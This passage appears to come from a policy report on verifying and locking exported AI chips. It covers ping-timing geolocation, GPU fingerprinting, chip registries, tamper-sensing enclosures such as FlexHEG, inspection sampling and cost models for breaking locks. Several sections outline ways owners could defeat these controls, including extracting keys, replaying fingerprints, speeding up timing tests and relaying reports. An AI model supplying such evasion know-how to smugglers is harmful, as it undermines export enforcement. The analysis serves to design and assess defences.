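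The accuracy of timing-based location checks depends mostly on having landmarks nearby. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed replies between rented GPUs and public measurement servers. For a GPU advertised as being in Sofia, the smallest circle that had to contain it had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of eleven false locations, but Reykjavik would have passed. They then tested a B200 GPU using 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network, which placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The closest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the GPU was within 79 km of it. An older V100 GPU, with no probe so near, was placed within 270 km of its declared site. One probe reported an impossibly fast reply because its own registered location was wrong,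 so the landmarks' locations need checking too.

### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared methods of locating exported chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which covers GPS, timed pings and inference from the networks a chip connects to. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed pings and physical inspections met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security.

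Security matters more than precision in location checks. GPS is far more precise than timing, but a chip's owner can feed a receiver false signals. For this reason, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne preferred timing and judged it precise enough for export enforcement in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which set out the timing method for AI chips in detail. CSET estimates that timing is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

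The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They concluded that a ping system with a small number of inspections would probably work best. The simulations can be used to rank the two methods, but not to predict how many smugglers a ping system would catch, because that depends on how smugglers respond to it. Feldgoise said that the amount of smuggling a ping system would deter is unknowable and that pings have "serious limitations".

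Published estimates of the cost of pings differ. Ansari and *Near-Term Verification Methods* both cite Brass and Aarne, but Ansari gives a total below $1 million over several years, while the other paper gives under $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. Across a fleet of 100,000 chips, the highest figure would be only $125 per chip a year.

### Chips that don't answer

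Pings reach only chips that are running and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods* notes that the system can't locate a chip during shipping or warehousing, when much diversion may happen. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Chips diverted this way might never answer a ping from where they were supposed to be.

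A regulator's main task would therefore be to work out why some chips are silent, meaning they don't respond to checks. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were switched off for repair at any time, investigators would have to account for 1,000 silent chips, and any smuggled ones would be hidden among them. A chip can also be active without revealing where it is. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips on the network of state-owned China Telecom because monitoring software on the machines was open to outsiders. Lava could not establish the chips' physical location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

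If the issuer renewed a licence only after a successful location check, a chip that didn't respond would eventually stop working. Petrie's licences work offline, but adding the check would require a live link for the timed ping. The check would also show the chip's location only at that moment, so an owner could pass it, collect a four-week licence and fly the chip elsewhere the next day.

A strong enough lock would make location checks unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that if a secure processor reliably enforced the rules on each chip, regulators could govern the chip remotely wherever it was.

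### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers would install themselves. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an NVIDIA official said then that delays in communicating with NVIDIA's servers would show a chip's location about as accurately as other internet-based services do, and that Blackwell chips would get the feature first. *Near-Term Verification Methods* also mentions a rudimentary prototype of ping timing on H100s.

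The service became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia's technical description mostly covers power, temperature and faults, and doesn't cover timing. A small open-source program on each server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. Once a day, or on request, it also collects a signed attestation report for Nvidia to check. The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, but attestation works only on the last two.

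That gap matters because Hopper includes the H100. The owner controls the server and could modify the program running on it. Without a signed report, a modified program could probably keep listing H100s that had left the building. On the newer chips, the owner would also have to get around the signature.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the service as using server data and communication delays to judge location. But Nvidia hasn't said when its new requirement for overseas cloud companies starts or how it will verify location in audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", about the Act's tracking requirements. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond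 to requests for confirmation. The service covers only GPUs whose operators have installed it, which a buyer of smuggled GPUs would not do.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Timing checks are reliable only if the key that signs the chip's responses stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that an attacker with physical access to the chip might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope, then leave a decoy to respond in its place. They propose identifying the chip instead by its manufacturing variations, which create small differences in circuit speed that affect how each chip behaves.

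The idea of identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their hardware comes from privacy research. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use these differences to distinguish otherwise identical computers. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long each processing block on a GPU takes to reach the shared cache, a small fast memory. Two GPUs of the same model had nearly the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across blocks differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time.

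Alpay and Alpay suggest that a chip's pattern of delays would expose a proxy answering in its place, but the pattern they use is fixed, so an owner can record it once and replay it from anywhere. In their setting, a customer also runs the measurement to check on the operator, whereas a lock must resist the chip's owner. Tee and Happel's method uses a fresh random number, or seed, for each check. Many small programs on the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the seed determines which of them take part and how long each one waits. The order in which they reach the counter is the fingerprint. The maker or regulator would run the test with many seeds before sale, store the results, and then use each seed for only one check.

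Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%. Identification would be much harder in a fleet of 100,000, where each round of checks would misidentify 1,200 chips even if the single-run accuracy held. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature.

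Timing is a harder problem. One run of the test takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light in fibre to travel 290,000 km and back. The verifier therefore has to subtract the time the test should take, and an owner who makes it run just 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Overclocking or a more efficient version of the program could achieve that. Tee and Happel list such speedups among the attacks that further research must rule out, along with simulating the chip on another machine.

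Registering each chip would also take almost 12 hours before sale, assuming a daily check for five years (1,825 seeds) and the eight registration runs per seed that Tee and Happel used. Unlike a verifier's public keys, the stored results would have to be kept secret, because anyone who copied them could answer the checks without the chip.

### Lists of approved machines

Location checks need a record to compare their results with. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that the Commerce Department keep a central registry of every exported chip's serial number, owner and registered location. Ansari compares such registries to nuclear material accounting, since they would follow each chip from manufacture to destruction. A registry would also help detect relayed reports if it recorded which GPUs belong in which server. A GPU would then stand out if it appeared to be in two servers or if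 its listed server was in another city.

A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence of a chip's location. US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro put copied serial labels on dummy machines to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Dummies would be easier to detect if a registry stored each chip's public key, because they could not sign a challenge with the matching private key.

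The registry would also let officials recall chips at random. They would pick serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Officials would have to switch each chip on and check its attestation report, since an owner could otherwise send a different chip with the right label.

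A study cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods* found that operators physically replaced about 0.45% of A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 GPUs would change its registry entries about 45 times a year for honest reasons. It could also report a working GPU as dead and sell it, unless the registry required owners to hand over dead chips before removing them from the list.

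## Enclosures that resist, reveal or respond to tampering

Licences, attestation reports and location checks depend on circuits that the owner can reach with a soldering iron or an ion beam. An enclosure is a physical housing that protects those circuits, whereas a secure enclave isolates data electronically.

Engineers call a housing tamper-resistant if it is hard to alter, tamper-evident if alteration leaves lasting signs, and tamper-responding if it destroys secrets or disables itself when someone breaks in. A bank's key-storage module set in solid epoxy is fairly tamper-resistant, because scraping away the epoxy without damaging the parts inside takes patience. It is also tamper-evident, because the damage is hard to hide from anyone who looks. But it isn't tamper-responding, so the keys stay in memory while the attacker scrapes.

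### The IBM 4758

Banks have decades of experience with tampering, because they had to protect customers' PINs from their own staff. They put the cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in strong metal cases. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how the makers of these modules and their attackers responded to each other.

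In the earliest modules, opening the lid tripped switches that cut power to the key memory, erasing the keys. Maintenance crews had to open the lid to change the batteries, and afterwards two or three managers were supposed to reload separate parts of the master key. Many managers found this tedious and gave all the parts to the engineer. In one case, a dishonest engineer persuaded managers to type the keys into a laptop that recorded them.

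Makers added light sensors and tilt switches, but an engineer could disable them on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better modules kept batteries and other replaceable parts outside a sealed core, so nobody had a legitimate reason to open it.

The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic module of the early 2000s, had a tamper-sensing membrane around its core. The membrane was a plastic sheet containing four overlapping, conductive zigzag tracks, and breaking a track erased the keys. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar plastic, so an attacker cutting inwards would struggle to find the tracks, let alone reconnect them. Aluminium shielding inside the membrane blocked radio signals that might have revealed what the processor was doing.

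Erasing a key completely is difficult. After one module had stored the same keys for years, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values when it was switched on again. Memory colder than about −20°C also keeps its contents for several seconds without power. Better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms as well as a membrane.

Even a good enclosure does not protect against flaws in the software inside it. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware, but they succeeded through its software. The banking program that most customers ran on it accepted commands from the host computer, and a programmer could combine permitted commands to make the module leak PINs or keys. In 2019 two other researchers took over a different maker's module through a buffer overflow, the kind of mistake that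 Pry found in Nvidia's firmware, and could extract all its secrets.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the top level of its original version. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Its four levels ask for increasing physical protection:

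| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Coatings or seals that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks on covers |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A sensing envelope around the whole module that erases keys when someone breaches it from any direction, even with the outside power off, plus protection against abnormal temperatures, abnormal voltages and fault injection |

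Anderson writes that the earlier versions left a huge gap between the top two levels, and that experts could often attack a Level 3 device easily. Few products reach Level 4. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but their makers publish little about how the defences work.

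The standard is designed for modules whose value lies in their secrets, so erasing the keys defeats a thief. Petrie's public-key licence locks for accelerators, however, hold no secret to erase, and an owner who breaks in wants the chip to keep computing. A useful tamper response therefore has to disable the accelerator or destroy something it can't run without.

### Why an accelerator is harder to seal

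#### Heat

IBM could wrap the 4758 in plastic because it was a card for a standard PCI slot, which supplies at most 25 watts. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Suppose a designer put a plastic sensing film 0.1 millimetres thick between the chip and its cooler. The B200's two pieces of silicon cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so the heat passing through would be about 750,000 watts per square metre. Common plastics conduct about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the temperature difference across the film would be

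750,000 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 375°C

The chip would fail long before it got that hot. A film in this position would have to be much thinner or conduct heat far better.

Alternatively, the cooler can go inside the enclosure, but then the heat has to get out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, already uses liquid cooling, which should make this easier.

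#### Links through the wall

A payment module exchanges short messages with a bank's computer, while an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over NVLink. The owner can tap or alter the traffic on any cable outside the enclosure, so it has to be encrypted before it leaves. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computation equivalent to about 3% of the chip's capacity, although dedicated circuits could do it more efficiently.

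Nvidia has since built much of this. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The owner can turn off Blackwell's encryption, so for a lock, the enclosure's own electronics would have to control the keys.

#### False alarms

A module that destroys itself when it gets too cold is hard to ship, since the temperature in aircraft holds can fall to −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so owners would tolerate very few such losses.

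Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that operators would accept 1% to 2% in extra costs in ordinary circumstances, and 5% to satisfy a regulation. If every false alarm destroyed an accelerator and the enclosure added no other cost, a 1% budget would allow one false alarm for every 100 chips over their working life, or one a year for every 500 chips if they last five years.

Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. But each added sensor raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three sensors had a 1% chance of a false alarm during the chip's life, and the sensors failed independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 3%. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut it to 0.03%, but an attacker would then have to disable only two sensors instead of all three. A cold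 aircraft hold might also set off all three together, in which case requiring agreement wouldn't help.

A milder first response to suspected tampering could reduce the harm from false alarms. *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* describes a prototype that distinguishes four kinds of physical attack from two kinds of normal conditions, responds in stages and can recover from a mistake. The prototype is meant for small networked military devices, so it doesn't show what the false-alarm rate would be in a data centre.

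#### Repairs

Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. A restart fixes some faults, but others need a technician. Early bank modules had problems when technicians had a reason to open the case.

Sealing each accelerator separately limits the problem. At the replacement rate mentioned earlier for A100s and H100s, about 0.45% a year, one accelerator has a 2% chance of needing replacement within five years, while a sealed rack of 72 has about an 80% chance of needing at least one replaced. With four spares added to the 72, about 97% of racks would last five years, counting only GPU failures. Large enclosures are also quicker to design, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an owner who got into one rack would reach all its accelerators.

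### Sensors that need no solid wall

Air vents and cables make it difficult to surround a server with an unbroken membrane. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), by Staat and colleagues, describes a system that instead monitors the radio signal between two antennas inside the case. Anything that enters the case changes how the waves reflect. The system could detect needles less than a millimetre thick in a full-sized server, and makers could fit it to existing machines.

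Technicians could also record a new normal signal after opening the server for a repair. On a locked accelerator, somebody other than the owner would have to authorise that reset, because otherwise the owner could alter the chip and record the altered state as normal. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds programmable surfaces that change how the radio waves reflect, to address some of the method's open problems.

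Active sensors need a battery because the owner could otherwise switch off the power before breaking in. A physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny, random manufacturing differences in a component into a secret key, avoids this need. If the component is a mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting it changes the measurements and the device can no longer work out the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends research on PUFs for this reason.

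A device may take seconds to work out its key from a PUF, so a running machine would still need faster sensors. The key then travels along internal wires that an attacker might probe. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the key unlocks something the chip needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the unlocked firmware once could use it on every chip, and that a single employee of the maker could leak it.

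At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice posted by jonathan h, the company claims that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed plan for a sealed accelerator is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) develops it from an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple. Dalrymple and his co-author Nora Ammann work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, which commissioned a longer, three-part version dated April 2025.

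Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe the design in the longer version:

1. An enclosure contains the accelerator, its memory and a small guarantee processor. The processor's design is public, so that rival governments can check it for backdoors.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which encrypts what leaves.
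3. The guarantee processor signs statements about the work, such as the total amount of computation used to train a model. It can also enforce rules, for example by refusing a training run above a set size.
4. Changing the rules requires signatures from an agreed group, which could include several governments. The processor may block the accelerator if the owner doesn't install updates at set intervals, such as every three months.
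5. If sensors detect a break-in, separate circuits erase all the secrets, including the key that signs the statements. They can also blow a large number of tiny fuses on the accelerator so that it never works again.

FlexHEG's guarantee processors handle the traffic between accelerators, so they can work out which machines are cooperating and add up their work, whereas Petrie's security blocks only count operations. The enclosure has to protect the connection between each accelerator and its guarantee processor as well as the chips themselves, or the owner could route the traffic around the guarantee processor.

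In the 2024 version, a break-in always disabled the accelerator. The 2025 version made this optional, because some uses don't need it. If governments only want reliable statements about past work, erasing the signing key is enough, since the opened device can't sign new ones. If the enclosure is meant to keep a lock in place, the accelerator has to stop working too, or the owner could break in, discard the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

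Disabling the chip is harder to guarantee than erasing a key. Ordinary working memory loses its contents without power, so a flat battery also erases the key, unless someone has chilled the memory. Blowing fuses requires energy at the moment of the break-in, so an owner who drained the battery first might get in safely. The accelerator could instead depend on a secret held in battery-powered memory, so that a flat battery would stop it, but this would give an honest owner another way to lose an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne also list stronger measures, such as discharging a capacitor into the chip's circuits.

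#### How close it is

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that new accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a maker began work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they favoured adding the hardware to existing machines. They considered the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, the most promising part to modify. A part added later is easier for an owner to separate from the accelerator, so the enclosure matters more.

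The 2024 report described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, with the AI processor accounting for most of the cost. The prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 version expressed confidence that some form of the idea was technically feasible, but said that "early versions may need to compromise on security and the sophistication of supported rules". In a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, davidad divided the problem into six smaller ones and said that not all were completely solved.

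Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably get through the best existing enclosures, but that the cost per device was hard to estimate. Petrie and colleagues expected to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras for the early systems. In Dalrymple's original vision, the enclosure would be so secure that no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. Petrie and colleagues now think this is unrealistic for early versions, which will probably need occasional physical inspections and therefore a register of owners and locations.

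### Relying on evidence instead

Tamper evidence is cheaper than tamper response because it needs no battery and no means of destroying the chip. It also can't destroy an accelerator by mistake. Petrie and Aarne start their research plan with it, and estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years.

Tamper evidence works only against an owner who admits inspectors and has something to lose if caught. Such an owner might still cheat if it thought the marks of tampering would go unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests.

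Even if the owner cooperates, inspectors must not announce in advance which machines they will examine, because the company could replace those machines with untouched ones. They would have to choose serial numbers at random on arrival, from a register that the company couldn't edit, and reach those chips before anyone could swap them.

Marks that reveal tampering must be hard to forge or repair. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some seals from the Cold War. A mesh that works as a physical unclonable function (PUF) would be a better mark, because an owner who cut and patched it would have to restore its exact electrical properties. Scanning the circuit board might reveal other changes, but in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) found that recent research on such methods rarely discusses implementation errors or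 the wider security design.

#### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of a large fleet has been altered and they examine *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a company has altered 500 of its 10,000 chips, or 5%. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 95% chance of being untouched. The chance that all 59 chips in a sample are untouched is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the company. The size of the fleet hardly matters. With 5,000 altered chips in a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 59 would give them about the same chance.

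Smaller amounts of cheating are much harder to find:

| Altered chips out of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they noticed only half, they would have to double the sample for 500 altered chips, to about 118.

The owner could also claim that the altered chips in the sample were broken or lost. If 5% of the chips were altered, a sample of 59 would include about three of them on average. If an honest company had 1% of its chips away for repair, three or more of the 59 would be missing in only about 2% of inspections. Three missing chips would therefore justify a larger sample, though they wouldn't prove cheating.

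#### The data centre as the enclosure

Inspectors can rely less on each seal if guards and cameras cover the whole building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has published plans along these lines for using existing hardware to verify compliance with AI agreements. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats access controls, guarding and inspection as prerequisites, and never relies on seals or PUFs alone.

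MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors and unannounced inspections. The parts would cost an estimated 1% or less of the price of the monitored computers, based on a three-week research project. The plan aims to limit secret communication out of the building to a few thousand bits a second, which is a narrower goal than protecting a lock. A related design, *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026), records traffic at the building's main connection. It works only if data has no other way out, and it does not include the physical monitoring needed to ensure that.

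None of these measures would reveal an unlock done entirely in software, which leaves the seals and the circuit board untouched. Inspectors could look for one by withholding new licences from the sampled chips and checking that the chips stop when their allowances run out. This test would expose any permanent unlock, but it could miss one that has to be reapplied at each start, like the GeForce unlock, because the owner could restart the chip without the unlock beforehand.

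## How much resistance is enough

No lock, enclosure or attestation scheme that anyone has proposed would stop every owner. Supporters of on-chip locks argue that a lock doesn't have to:

1. A lock can be useful even if some people can break it.
2. It is strong enough if breaking it costs an owner more than obeying it.
3. To make it that strong, designers have to close off scalable attacks, which spread at almost no cost, and make per-chip attacks expensive.
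4. Present techniques may therefore be enough against most owners.

Ansari makes this case most explicitly. He wants breaking a lock to cost commercial firms and well-resourced non-state groups more than complying. Against a state, he asks only that tampering leave evidence that inspectors could find by cutting chips open or checking a registry for inconsistencies. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can often detect when a country diverts nuclear material, though they can't physically stop it.

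### Locks that some people can break

Supporters of the Chip Security Act don't expect tracking to be perfect. The office of Senator Cotton, the Act's Senate sponsor, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof".

In a reply to the CNAS and RAND proposals, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) set a higher standard, arguing that an on-chip lock "must be near perfect to provide long term value". He compared such locks to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games.

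Computing power, unlike a film, can't be copied. Once someone strips the protection from a film, everyone can have a copy without breaking anything, but an owner with 10,000 chips has to unlock all 10,000. Chip locks fail more like film protection when the chips share a flaw, because people can then copy the unlocking program, as they did with the CMP 170HX.

Rohlf makes a similar distinction, asking that the cost of an attack grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Ansari wants something close to this, but they disagree about whether makers can achieve it. Rohlf assumes that attackers will find any flaw. The iPhone's secure enclave has largely held up, but Rohlf expects people to put far more effort into unlocking export-controlled accelerators than anyone has put into unlocking a phone.

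### An illustrative cost model

The figures in this model are invented to show how the costs combine. Suppose a company wants 10,000 unlocked chips, which cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in all. It spends $10 million developing an attack and then $5,000 on each chip, including the cost of chips it breaks:

$10 million + (10,000 × $5,000) = $60 million

That adds 20% to the purchase price, which a determined buyer would probably pay. If unlocking cost $100,000 a chip, the total would be $1.01 billion, more than three times the price of the chips, and the attack would not be worth doing.

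Broken chips can account for much of the cost of an attack. Say each attempt takes $1,500 of work and one in ten ruins the chip. Ten attempts cost $15,000 in work and one $30,000 chip, and leave nine working chips, so each costs $5,000 to unlock. If three attempts in four ruined the chip, each working chip would cost $96,000 to unlock. A designer who can't make an attack slow can therefore make it likely to destroy the chip, for example with an enclosure that disables the chip when someone opens it.

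A scalable break changes the result completely. Suppose that installing an unlocking program takes $50 of a technician's time per chip.

| Attack | Development | Cost per chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip attack on a weak lock | $10 million | $5,000 | $60 million | 20% |
| Per-chip attack on a strong lock | $10 million | $100,000 | $1.01 billion | 337% |
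| Scalable break, paid for by one owner | $10 million | $50 | $10.5 million | 3.5% |
| Scalable break, using a published program | None | $50 | $0.5 million | 0.2% |

The strong lock would give no protection if it had a flaw that software could exploit, because the owner would never have to pay the $100,000.

Development costs matter most to small owners. If an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 and costs $5,000 to unlock, the owner gains $25,000 on each and recovers the $10 million development cost after 400 chips. If AI tools cut that cost to $1 million, 40 chips would be enough.

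Even a lock that buyers routinely break reduces how much computing power they get. For $360 million, a buyer could have 12,000 chips with no lock, 10,000 with the weak lock or about 2,700 with the strong one.

The lock may also get cheaper to break as it ages, just as the cost of reading a server's memory bus has fallen. If the cost of breaking the strong lock halves every year and the value of the chip halves every two years, both would be about $9,000 after about three and a half years, and from then on the lock would be worth breaking.

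### What obeying costs

Suppose obeying a lock costs a lawful company 2% of the purchase price, or $6 million, in paperwork and interruptions. Petrie and Aarne guessed that operators would accept extra costs of about that size. Even the weak lock would cost ten times as much to break.

Once an unlocking program is public, however, the company could save $5.5 million by using it. If officials caught one offender in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $55 million to outweigh the saving. The lock would then rely on inspections and fines, although it appeals to export officials because it enforces the rules by itself.

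A smuggler who obeys the lock has a chip that won't run, so the useful comparison is between the total cost of getting a locked chip to work and the cost of the cheapest other source of computing power. Each chip with the weak lock costs $36,000 by the time it works, and a smuggler would pay that if an unlocked equivalent cost more.

Some buyers already seem to accept high costs and risks. US prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Fortune (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. At that scale, spending $10 million to develop an attack would add 0.4% to the cost of the hardware.

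A government may value computing power far above its price, for instance for military work or when export controls prevent it from buying enough chips. If it valued an unlocked chip at $150,000, it would gain from breaking even the strong lock, since the chip and the attack together would cost $131,000.

Ansari still considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. His argument applies only to attacks that need laboratory work on each chip. His other safeguard, evidence of tampering, works only if inspectors can examine the chips. A country that has signed a treaty may let them in, but one that receives smuggled chips has no reason to.

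### Ways to avoid the lock

The price of unlocked chips limits how much tamper resistance is useful, because an owner doesn't need to break a lock if unlocked computing power is available elsewhere. If a smuggler sells an unlocked chip for $45,000, a buyer won't spend more than $15,000 on unlocking one that costs $30,000. Making the lock cost more than $15,000 to break achieves nothing until unlocked chips become more expensive. Rohlf goes too far in arguing that there is "no protection at all" unless every GPU powerful enough to fall under export controls has a lock, because unlocked chips are scarce and smuggling them costs money.

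Unlocked chips are still reaching China. In September, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips that got there through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. In October, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was trivial compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). If Nvidia is right, locking new chips would make less difference to China than supporters of locks hope.

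Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, as described in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An accelerator in Malaysia could hold a valid on-chip licence, pass every location check and still be used by a customer in China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring government permission to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Another bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate these rentals.

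A licence issuer could refuse to renew licences for operators that don't identify their customers. Nvidia has started asking cloud companies to guarantee that restricted firms won't use their chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. With a lock, the issuer could stop the chips of an operator that broke its promise, but only after someone discovered the breach.

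Training across ordinary internet connections creates another gap. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents. If the method works for much larger models, a developer could combine small groups of unlocked chips that are too far apart to form a conventional cluster. Ansari notes that nobody knows how well models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

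### Whether present techniques are enough

CNAS wrote that much of what an on-chip lock needs is "already widely deployed on various chips". It also wrote that such mechanisms are "only useful insofar as they reliably work" when people try to defeat them, and that existing ones need hardening first. RAND wanted more research on keeping them secure when an adversary has them. Petrie and colleagues, quoted by Ansari, said that reaching a high standard of physical security for FlexHEG "could take several years".

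How much resistance is enough depends on the owner. A cloud company with lawful customers, and with employees who might report tampering, would probably obey even a firmware lock, because breaking it would put the whole business at risk. A smuggler already takes a legal risk by having the chips, so breaking the lock adds little to that risk, and one firmware flaw like the one in the CMP 170HX would be enough to defeat it. Petrie's security blocks or a sealed enclosure might raise the cost of an attack towards the $100,000 in the model, but nobody has built either and measured it. Ansari's conclusion is therefore reasonable for most companies, but export officials mainly want to stop the smugglers.

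CNAS suggested a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. It also proposed letting makers export to riskier destinations in stages, as their security features are shown to work. A prize would be useful, but an unclaimed one would be weak evidence that the chips were secure. In the model, an owner of 10,000 locked chips could gain up to $290 million from a scalable break, and so would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

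### Backdoors added before sale

Everything so far assumes that the lock works as designed when the chip leaves the factory. Someone who tampered with the chip's design or manufacture could add a backdoor, such as a secret number that the lock accepts in place of a licence. As Ansari warned, the backdoor would be in every chip of a production run. In the cost model, it would act like a scalable break that only the people who planted it could use, so it would be easier to hide.

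Modern chips include ready-made circuits from many outside suppliers, any of which could be the source of a backdoor. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions this use of outside circuits as a reason why adding his security blocks would be routine. Manufacturing is more concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC dominating production of the most advanced chips. That leaves fewer factories to guard, but an intruder at one of them could affect most of the world's accelerators.

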